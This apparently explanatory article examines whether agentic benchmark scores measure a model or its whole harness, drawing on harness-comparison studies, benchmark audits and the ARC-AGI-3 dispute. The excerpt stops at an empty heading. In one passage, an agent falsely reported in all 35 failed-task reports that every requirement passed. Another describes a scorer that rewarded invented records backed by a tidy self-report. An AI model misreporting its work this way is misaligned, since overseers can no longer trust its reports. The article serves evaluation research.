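# Attributing agentic benchmark scores to models or to whole agent systems

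## What is being scored when an AI agent takes a test

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. It reads the result of each action and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. Developers measure agents with agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check at the end of each. For example, SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from popular Python projects, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source code. The main reported score is usually the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks the agent solves with one attempt at each.

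A language model is a trained network that takes in text or images and outputs text. Some of that text may be a request to run a command, but other software has to run it. This software, called the harness (many authors write "scaffold"), also builds the model's context, which is everything the model receives as input at a given step. It manages the history and controls when the run ends. An agent system is one model in one harness, with stated settings and a stated budget. The score comes from the whole agent system, but leaderboards and papers usually print it beside the model's name.

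That habit can do harm because a model may perform much better in one harness than in another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 under several harnesses. In OpenHands, an open-source harness that serves models from many developers, Claude solved 36 tasks (57.14%) and GPT solved 31 (49.21%). In PI, a much leaner harness, Claude solved 19 (30.16%) and GPT solved 38 (60.32%). Someone choosing between the models would therefore pick a different one depending on which harness's figures they saw. Each figure counts one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands may be luck, but its drop from 36 tasks to 19 is much harder to attribute to chance.

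### One coding task from start to finish

In a task like those in SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Suppose the harness is Codex CLI, which is a native harness, meaning that its developer, OpenAI, built it for its own models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how Codex handles such a request.

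The harness and OpenAI's server assemble the prompt before the model produces any output. Codex sends standing instructions and a list of tools: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and any tools the user has added. It then describes the sandbox (the restricted area in which shell commands may run), names the current folder and finally gives the bug report. OpenAI's server orders the opening items and adds its own system message. Codex also has different standing instructions for different models, so swapping one GPT model for another changes part of the prompt even if the evaluator changes nothing else.

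The model now makes its first decision, which is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request that the shell print a certain file. The model decides which file to open and whether to run the existing tests before editing anything, but it can choose only from the tools on the list. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a test of nine models under their native harnesses and under Terminus-2, a harness that offers a command line but no built-in tools for images or the web. The paper attributes part of the gap between the two sets of results to those missing tools, and warns against blaming every failure on the model.

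A tool call is also only a proposal. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes the model's proposals from the actions the harness executes, because one model output may lead to no action or to several. In Codex, the harness runs the command, appends its output to the prompt and queries the model again.

How the harness runs a command can determine whether the model passes a task. Li and colleagues describe a task in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in an image. Under two harnesses, PI and openJiuwen, the model started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for input. PI's shell has no default time limit and the model had set none, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without a result. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and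 returned a timeout message. Kimi then identified the missing quit command, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed, all within 11 minutes.

The model wrote the faulty script in both runs, and the harness caused the silence that followed in PI. Even here, responsibility is hard to divide cleanly, because a model can set its own time limits, as GPT-6 Astra did on 56–67% of its shell calls in PI. Li and colleagues also point out that the successful run was partly lucky, since the command that hung had already produced the file.

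Every round of this loop makes the prompt longer, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. The harness controls when this happens, and the model has to continue from what is left. Some harnesses never compact the history. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness for coding tasks, just adds each step to the end of the message list. In one Terminal-Bench run with Kimi, openJiuwen reduced 1,450 messages to three, from roughly 834,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 7,800, and still kept the location of the work, the measured results and a point from which to resume. This was the only one of Kimi's 63 tasks there that triggered compression, so on many tasks this part of the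 harness makes no difference.

Both the model and the harness can determine when a run ends. In Codex, the model ends its turn by writing a message to the user with no further tool call. A harness can also end the run earlier or prompt the model to continue. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and this rule ended 55 runs across the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. In 48 of those runs, Kimi had kept sending an edit request that lacked a required part. When a limit on output length cuts the model off mid-turn, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

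The settings in that study show how far apart four harnesses can be on tools, history and stopping:

| Harness | Tools | Treatment of history | Limit on turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 5 | keeps everything, in a window of 1 million tokens | 500 steps, and a detector for repeated failures |
| DeepSeek Harness | 26 | compaction at 80% of the window | none |
| PI | 4 | compaction near the window's limit | none |
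| openJiuwen | 7 | built-in compression | 8 outer rounds |

The last part of the test is the check, which belongs to neither the model nor the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state in which it left its environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a bug report in SWE-bench Verified, the scorer runs the project's tests, and the agent passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the existing ones still do. The agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the score. Such accounts can be wrong. Of Kimi's 45 failed Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, 35 ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed that every requirement had passed verification.

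Scoring can also be flawed. In a flight-booking test that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the scorer marked it as a failure.

### The same run in symbols

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines the harness as three procedures. Its experiments use medical tasks, but the definition is not specific to medicine. The state at step *t*, written *sₜ*, consists of the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget.

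- *C* builds the context. It turns the state into the model's input, *cₜ* = *C*(*sₜ*).
- *U* executes and updates. It takes the state and the model's output *aₜ*, acts on the environment, and gives back an observation *oₜ* and the next state *sₜ₊₁*.
- *T* decides when to stop. The loop continues for as long as *T*(*sₜ*) = 0.

The model, *M*, runs between *C* and *U*. It samples *aₜ* from its possible responses to *cₜ*, its only input. If *C* leaves out a file or an error message, the model can learn of it only by making another tool call. When the loop ends, the task's scorer turns the record of the run into a number between 0 and 1.

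In many harnesses, the model itself writes the summary during compaction. Wang and colleagues count such extra calls as part of *U* because the harness makes the calls and controls how their results are used, even though the quality of the summary might seem attributable to the model.

The benchmark score is the average of the task scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write it as *B*(*M*, *H*), a function of the model *M* and the harness *H*. The score also depends on the budget, the environment and the scorer, so a fuller version would be *B*(*M*, *H*; budget, environment, scorer). Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add the effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends on an answer and can change results even when the model's name and the harness's code stay the same. They also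 cite an AI21 analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, in which the sandbox's computing resources and the random seed changed the pass rate even when the model and harness were fixed.

Authors disagree on what *H* includes. Wang and colleagues place the time limit and context window size outside the harness and hold them constant while harnesses vary, but they count retry and stopping rules as part of the harness. Zhang and Xu's group propose a disclosure form that lists step and task budgets as part of the harness. *When Agents Fail* likewise includes the enforcement of budgets and permissions in the harness, but excludes the environment and the success criteria. One study's "harness effect" may therefore include a budget difference that another study has removed, so readers comparing the two need to know whether each held budgets constant.

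### Three readings of one number

Readers use *B*(*M*, *H*) in three ways, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue are incompatible. A researcher comparing scores across papers to find the better model treats the score as a property of the model. Someone following a benchmark's scores over the years treats it as a sign of the field's progress. A company choosing an agent to deploy treats it as a property of the deployed agent. They claim that, as scores are now reported, only the last reading is well defined.

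The problem with reading a score as the model's alone is that it also depends on the harness. The researcher wants something that depends only on *M*, but has *B*(*M₁*, *H₁*) from one paper and *B*(*M₂*, *H₂*) from another. Both the model and the harness differ, and often neither paper describes its harness. Gorinova and colleagues make the same point about coding benchmarks, saying that such a comparison is between two systems, however the table labels them.

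Comparisons over time have the same defect. Last year's best score and this year's typically come from different models in different harnesses, so the rise combines the effects of both. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) of Google describe a similar problem for harness developers who run Terminal-Bench, see the total move by a few points and have no idea why. The objection to comparisons over time seems weaker than the one against the model reading, however. Someone who only wants to know what the best available agents can do may take the rise at face value, but it would be a mistake to credit all of it to better models.

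When a score is read as describing a deployed agent, there is no need to separate the model from the harness, because the company will run the two together and the score describes the combination. Some critics go further and argue that separating them is artificial, since every working agent is a model in a harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this argument for deployment but reject it for any evaluation meant to compare models.

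Even for deployment, a well-defined score applies only to a buyer who runs the same harness with a similar budget, on work that resembles the benchmark's tasks. A buyer who does not know which harness produced the score cannot tell whether it applies to them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, accordingly treats a score as interpretable only together with the runtime configuration that produced it.

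How badly a score misleads when it is attributed to the model alone is an empirical question. If changing the harness added the same number of points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same, and the published scores would be good enough for choosing between models. Claude's and GPT's scores moved in opposite directions between OpenHands and PI, but that is one pair of models on 63 tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recognise two ways to get evidence about the model. In a locked-harness comparison, the evaluator runs every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only. In a factorial comparison, the evaluator runs every model in every harness, so an analyst can estimate the separate contributions of model and harness, and how much the result depends on the particular pairing.

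## Choosing a harness: standard, the developer's own, or the best known

The choice of harness limits what an agentic benchmark score can show. In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT advise leaderboard designers who want to know how models will perform in typical use to hold the harness constant, using the one people will actually use. To find the most that a system can achieve under ideal conditions, they advise running each model in several harnesses and taking the best result.

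The rule doesn't cover an evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves, with no particular deployment in mind, and many readers use leaderboards for this. Such an evaluator can run every model in one standard harness, run each model in its developer's own harness, try several harnesses and report the best result, or run every model in every harness.

### One standard harness for every model

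A standard harness shows how models compare when they all receive the same instructions, tools and limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, published the newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* in December 2025. The post, which gives its authors' own views, recommends a standard harness for comparing models and suggests that mini-SWE-agent is usually enough. Even so, Epoch AI concluded in a review of SWE-bench Verified that the harness determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

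According to the post, customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and invites hill-climbing, where developers keep adjusting the harness until the benchmark score rises, whether or not the agent gets better at anything else. With a single harness, no model gets more of this tuning than another, so any difference between two models' scores must come from the change of model or from chance.

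The usual objection to a standard harness is that using the same one for every model can still favour some of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that any standard harness contains design choices that interact with particular models' properties. A model trained on one style of tool call may do badly in a harness that requires another.

Results from a set of desktop tasks show how much this can matter. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MacAgentBench*, ran eight general-purpose models in three harnesses on 676 tasks across 25 Mac applications, such as Notes, Calendar and VS Code. The baseline harness gives the model screenshots and lets it use the mouse and keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several cooperating agents. OpenClaw gives the model a command line and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications, along with a library of prewritten recipes for common jobs.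 These are the pass rates for five of the models:

| Model | Screenshots only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 would lead Claude by 19 points if the screenshot harness were the standard and trail it by 13 if OpenClaw were, even though both models would be tested the same way in each case. Choosing the simplest harness doesn't avoid the problem, because the screenshot harness is the simplest of the three and suits Claude worst. Claude averaged 27.1 steps there, compared with 13.2 for GPT, and runs were capped at 50 steps, so part of Claude's low score may come from the step limit.

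InternVL3.5-14B scored zero in OpenClaw for a different reason. Fu and colleagues found that the model could not produce the tool-call format OpenClaw requires, and its runs lasted a single step. It passed 13.5% of the tasks in AgentS3, so the zero is a poor measure of how well it can use a Mac.

The interface through which the harness reaches the model can also lower a model's score. Many evaluators use a generic one, called ChatCompletions, because it works with nearly every provider. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between this interface and its own on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. Both companies have an interest in the higher score, but an evaluator who ignores their figures and uses the same interface for every model may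 be putting some models at a disadvantage.

Many companies build their own harness or use one that serves several developers' models. For them, a model that works poorly with unfamiliar tools is a worse choice, and a standard harness measures some of that weakness. This is a fair reply to the objection, but it is less convincing when the mismatch is one that any competent customer would fix before launch, such as the wrong interface.

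A standard harness may also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a reader comparing scores from before and after needs to know which version produced each. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a locked harness excludes any gains from better harnesses, and that its scores may fall further and further behind what people can do with the same models. They also doubt that the field will ever settle on one harness, because developers compete partly on their harnesses.

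### Each model in its native harness

Running Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex shows buyers what they would get from each developer's product. This follows the first half of Gundlach's rule, as long as buyers do use those products. Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for a slightly different purpose, assessing what the most capable systems can do. Standard harnesses can understate those capabilities. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

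When each model is tested in its developer's own harness, the score also reflects the work of the engineers who built the harness. If Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, the reason may be a better model, a better harness, or a better fit between the two. A company therefore can't learn from the result which model to put in its own harness.

Giving every model the winner's harness wouldn't remove the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a developer can improve its model and harness together. Anthropic, for example, could train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code while using what it knows about Claude to adjust Claude Code. A company can't do this with a model it doesn't control. Gundlach and colleagues can't show from their data that Anthropic benefits in this way, although Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark they examined.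 If joint training becomes important, they expect Claude to work less well in other harnesses, whose results might even fall when a new Claude model arrives. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a Terminal-Bench harness from the software company LangChain scored lower with a model other than the one it was tuned around.

None of this matters to someone buying the whole product, but it is a defect when a table lists the resulting scores under the heading "model". A similar disagreement underlies the dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a standard harness and 99.9% in one with features that OpenAI had designed.

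Some models have no native harness, since a developer may release a model without any agent product. The evaluator then has to pick a harness for that model, while its rivals run in software built for them.

### Several harnesses, with the best result reported

The best result across several harnesses is the natural choice for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job at all. A model may fail in one harness because of the harness, as with InternVL's zero in OpenClaw, so it helps to try others. This is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, harness and budget to get a model to perform as well as it can. The best harness varied by model in *MacAgentBench*, where OpenClaw gave the highest scores for Claude, GPT and Gemini, but AgentS3 did for Qwen3VL-32B.

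An evaluator can try a fixed set of harnesses or search for the best-known result, which is the highest credible score anyone has obtained with the model under any harness. Best-known results are hard to compare between models because they depend on how much effort each model has attracted. Hundreds of engineers may have tuned harnesses for a popular model while nobody has tried to improve on the default for an obscure one, so a gap between their best-known results may mostly reflect popularity. Trying the same harnesses with the same budget for every model makes the effort more equal, but the set may not contain a good harness for each model. GPT-5.4's score varied by only 2.3 points across the three Mac harnesses, which could mean that it was close to its limit or that none of the three suited it particularly well.

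High scores can also come from overfitting. Gundlach and colleagues warn that harnesses specialised for one benchmark may lose their advantage on other work. The highest of several noisy scores is also more likely than the others to have benefited from luck, which biases it somewhat upward. And a developer that is free to choose the harness can choose the one that makes its model look best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mainly propose that everyone disclose their harness, but they concede that disclosure alone may not solve this problem.

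These problems matter a great deal when someone reads a table of such results as a ranking. They matter much less when the question is only whether a model can reach some level of performance, because one legitimate, repeatable success shows that it can, however much effort it took.

### Every model in every harness

A factorial comparison is the only option that reliably shows whether the ranking of models depends on the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a minimum of two models and two harnesses, with the tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules held constant. If Fu and colleagues had used only one of their three harnesses, they would have reported a clear winner between Claude and GPT, with no way of knowing that the result depended on which harness they chose.

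The obvious cost of running a grid of models and harnesses is money. At the average prices in *MacAgentBench*, one pass over the 676 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $660 with screenshots, $880 in AgentS3 and $910 in OpenClaw. The total grows with the number of models times the number of harnesses times the number of repeated runs.

Some models also don't work with some harnesses. Fu and colleagues tested 16 models, but eight were specialists in operating graphical interfaces and could not reliably write the action formats that AgentS3 and OpenClaw expect, so the group ran them with screenshots only. If an evaluator leaves out the combinations that don't work, averages across models and harnesses are no longer fair. Scoring them as zero, as happened with InternVL, mixes compatibility failures with task failures.

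Even a complete grid covers only the harnesses in it. There is no agreed way to sample harnesses, so an average over three of them has no clear meaning for someone who uses a fourth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list this as an open question. They note that the measured effect of harnesses depends on which ones the evaluator chose, and that the field has no standard way to measure how different two harnesses are.

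A reasonable compromise for ranking models is to run them all in one standard harness, then rerun the leading models in a second harness that works quite differently. The second step adds a few runs. If the order holds, readers can have more confidence in it. If it changes, the operator should name the harness when reporting the ranking.

### Is separating the two a category error?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask about the model apart from the harness. Critics who call the separation artificial would say that attributing an agent's performance to either one is a category error (assigning a property to the wrong kind of thing), because only the pair solves tasks. On this view, we can't say how good a model is at fixing bugs, just as we can't say how fast an engine goes on the motorway without knowing which car it is in.

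Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who accept the argument only for deployment, reply that an evaluation comparing models has to isolate what the model contributes. This explains why people need the separation, but a sceptic could answer that the need doesn't show that a separate contribution exists. A better defence is that models are replaceable. A company can keep its harness, swap one model for another and measure the change in pass rate. The difference *B*(*M₁*, *H*) − *B*(*M₂*, *H*) is well defined for any harness *H* that runs both models.

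The objection does refute a stronger claim, that each model has a single score independent of the harness. On the Mac tasks, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude lowers the pass rate by 19.2 points with screenshots, but raises it by 8.0 points in AgentS3 and 13.0 in OpenClaw. All three figures are valid measures of what the model contributes, and there is no such measure without a harness.

### When a score reflects the model's own decisions

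Even a careful comparison in a standard harness can fail to measure the models if the harness's code does the work the benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark they audited after its harness, scorer and leaderboard were in place. The agent has to collect trade records page by page from a simulated data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows, then submit a clean set.

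In the original harness, ordinary code retried the failed requests, worked through the pages, removed duplicates and summary rows, and submitted the result. The model filled in a few blanks in a template. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The scorer had a separate fault. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

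From this case Zhang, Motaali and colleagues derive a condition for crediting the model. Let *D*_claimed be the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, and *D*_model the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. The score can support a claim about the model's capability only if

*D*_claimed ⊆ *D*_model,

that is, if the model makes every decision that the benchmark claims to test. Where the condition fails, the benchmark's designers can either return the missing decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the whole system.

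The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The score must also depend on whether the work is correct, and the model must have a real choice. Formally, if *A* is the model's action and *Y* the outcome, the variance of *A* must be above zero, and the expected value of *Y* must differ between at least two actions. One version of ComtradeBench left the model a single decision, whether to retry or skip after an error. No model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so the test could not measure how well models make that decision, and more runs wouldn't have helped.

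To test the diagnosis, the group changed the harness and the scorer separately. Seven models attempted a task involving duplicate records, with five runs in each harness, and both scorers marked every run. The new scorer used F₁, a measure that falls when an agent submits wrong records or leaves out right ones.

| Who handles the execution | Scores from the original scorer | Scores against the correct records |
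|---|---|---|
| The harness's code | 0.987 for all seven models | 1.000 for all seven models |
| The model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files, so even a better scorer could not separate them. With the reduced harness and the original scorer, the models' scores differed, but some were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B received 0.523 for submissions that contained no correct records. Only the reduced harness and the better scorer together gave a meaningful result. Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o mini and Llama scored zero.

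GPT-4o's failures show the kind of behaviour that the original harness had hidden. In a longer series of 30 runs on this task, the model always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it kept repeating the same request and finally submitted an empty file. The service's error message carried a misleading flag that invited a retry, though the model sometimes worked out that the flag was wrong. A harness that goes through the pages automatically gives the model no chance to make this mistake or recover from it.

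The zeros need more caution because the reduced harness also requires the model to write out every cleaned record itself. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the harness handled the writing, but submitted nothing when it had to do the writing too. On another task, with 750 records, the limit on output length capped F₁ at roughly 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, however good their decisions, and the group left that task out of its main results. A harness can therefore leave too much to the model as well as too little. Reducing the harness ensures that the model makes the decisions under test, but it introduces its own biases because unrelated work can still affect the score.

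The evidence for the condition also comes mainly from one artificial benchmark with an unusually intrusive harness. On tau-bench the same group did something more limited. They ran three models in all four harnesses that come with the benchmark, on the same 15 retail tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
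| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in "act" but came last in "react", where its score was 0.267 lower. That is a difference of only four tasks, because each model attempted 15 in each harness. None of the differences between a model's best and worst harness was statistically significant, and when the group reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. The changes in ranking may therefore be noise. All three models did worst in "react", which is a more consistent result.

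Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a tau-bench score describes a model and harness together. That seems right, but their condition concerns harnesses taking decisions away from the model, which the grid doesn't show. A score can differ between harnesses because they treat the same mistake differently. In tau-bench, a badly formed tool call ends the run in the tool-calling harness, while the "react" harness lets the model continue. The group acknowledges that it has not yet performed a controlled transfer of decisions on any benchmark other than its own.

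### Recipes, and tools that the model writes itself

A harness can supply much of the solution even when the model takes every action. For example, Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* describes OpenClaw recipes for managing reminders through a command-line tool and for collecting issues from GitHub. The model carries out the steps, but someone else has already worked out a method.

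Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's advantage primarily to this library. Their evidence is a comparison between tasks that have a matching recipe and tasks that don't:

| Model and tasks | OpenClaw | AgentS3 | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with recipe | 89.4% | 84.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no recipe | 45.6% | 48.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4, with recipe | 77.9% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
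| GPT-5.4, no recipe | 33.8% | 41.9% | 45.6% |

Claude scored 33.5 points higher in OpenClaw than with screenshots on tasks with a recipe, and still 29.4 points higher on tasks without one. Help Net Security's conclusion that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on tasks without a recipe is therefore wrong for Claude. Claude's lead over AgentS3, which has no recipes, did disappear on those tasks. Fu and colleagues also report that five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw than with screenshots when no recipe applied. Two of these are the InternVL models, which scored zero in OpenClaw with or without a recipe, and two are Qwen models that trailed by 2.5 points or less. GPT-5.4, which trailed by 11.9 points, is the only clear case of a model that worked in OpenClaw but did much worse there than with screenshots.

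The comparison is also weaker than a direct test, because the tasks with recipes may be easier for other reasons. Claude in AgentS3 had no recipes, yet it also did far better on those tasks, passing 84.3% of them against 48.8% of the tasks without recipes. The comparison also leaves out tasks where it was unclear whether a recipe applied. These appear to be the 140 tasks that involve several applications, because the published percentages fit groups of 376 and 160 tasks, which together are exactly 140 short of the full set. Claude passed 63.6% of those 140 in OpenClaw and 40.7% in AgentS3, a difference of about 32 tasks. OpenClaw's whole lead over AgentS3 with Claude is about 46 tasks, so most of it comes from tasks that the recipe analysis doesn't cover. Running OpenClaw on the same tasks without the library would give a much better estimate of what the recipes contribute.

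How much of the 73.7% to credit to Claude depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that Claude can operate a Mac with OpenClaw's tools and instructions, the recipes are part of the stated conditions. But if the claim is that Claude can work out how to do these jobs itself, finding a method belongs to *D*_claimed, and on tasks with recipes, Claude is given at least some of the method.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how capabilities transfer between models, distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. It counts a capability as present when average performance stays well above a baseline across similar questions and prompts, and survives small changes to both. A recipe may bring out something latent by reminding the model of a command it already knows, or supply information the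 model lacked by explaining a program it has never encountered. Both raise the score by the same route, but an evaluator can get some idea of which is happening by rewording the recipe, or altering the task until the recipe no longer quite fits, and checking whether the model still succeeds.

The opposite case is a model that writes its own tools. Gundlach and colleagues mention that future models might build what they need as they go, making elaborate harnesses unnecessary, but they think it more likely that harnesses will stay important or become more so. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also doubt that better models will remove the need for harnesses. They point out that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of dropping them.

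Under the condition that Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose, a script that the model writes during a task counts in the model's favour, because the model recognised that it needed a tool, wrote it and had to deal with any bugs. If an engineer writes the same script and puts it in the harness beforehand, the agent may get the same score, but the engineer deserves the credit for that part of the work. Agents that save their scripts for later tasks fall between the two. The model wrote the tool, but it starts the later task with a solution already written. A fair comparison of two such agents would need to start both with an empty script library, or at least report what each library contained when the test began.

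## A worked case: one model's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same puzzle games and published both results in September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could still see when it chose its next move. Neither harness gave the model hints about the games or a way to run code.

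### The games and the case for a bare harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the game works. Later levels combine the mechanics introduced in earlier ones.

ARC Prize scores each level an agent completes by dividing a human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squaring the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. An agent can therefore lose points by using extra actions as well as by getting stuck, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean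 that it solved 62.7% of the games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "Semi-Private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and another 55 that it keeps for a competition. The official leaderboard uses the Semi-Private games.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, chose to test models with almost no harness because it wanted to know how a model copes with a problem nobody has prepared it for. If a harness were full of game strategies, the score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote them. Every model therefore got the same short prompt and no tools, and its visible reply carried over to the next turn.

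The foundation had some evidence for this position. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored zero both ways. The foundation concluded that gains from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, and that the format in which models received the games was not limiting their scores. The example doesn't fully support the second conclusion. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids, but without the Duke harness it might still have lacked something that models normally rely on.

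### The two settings that OpenAI changed

OpenAI made that argument in July 2026 about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private games. GPT-5.5 before it had scored 0.4%. ARC Prize had already reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see where they went wrong (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI did a similar analysis of Sol and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

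Sol writes private reasoning before it replies, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 grids at most. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, and ARC Prize lets a model take up to five times the human number. A model could easily lose the record of its first experiments before it finished such a level.

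OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games through its own API with two settings turned on. One kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and the other compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Both settings match how OpenAI trains and deploys its models. During training, a model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation, so the model has little reason to copy its conclusions into the visible reply. This may be why Sol's notes were so brief. If the harness removes the reasoning, the model is left with a list of moves and no record of what each was supposed to test. For example, if it clicked on a block to find out whether blocks of that colour can move, the history would show the click and the new grid, but not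 the reason for the click.

Deleting the oldest messages first removes the early levels, which teach the rules. Compaction instead summarizes earlier messages, so it can preserve a rule from level 1 while discarding the grids that revealed it. OpenAI adds that deletion keeps the model's context nearly full for much of the game, which can slightly impair its performance.

The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI published only the score with both turned on. OpenAI was also testing its own product, on games that anyone can study. It set the limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, although it considers the two nearly equivalent for text that is mostly grids.

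ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or given knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. The article also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. This would have made the bare harness less neutral than it looked.

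The claim in the article's headline is unsound because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the Semi-Private ones. Sol's official scores on the two sets, 13.3% and 7.8%, show that the sets aren't interchangeable.

### Astra's scores in both harnesses

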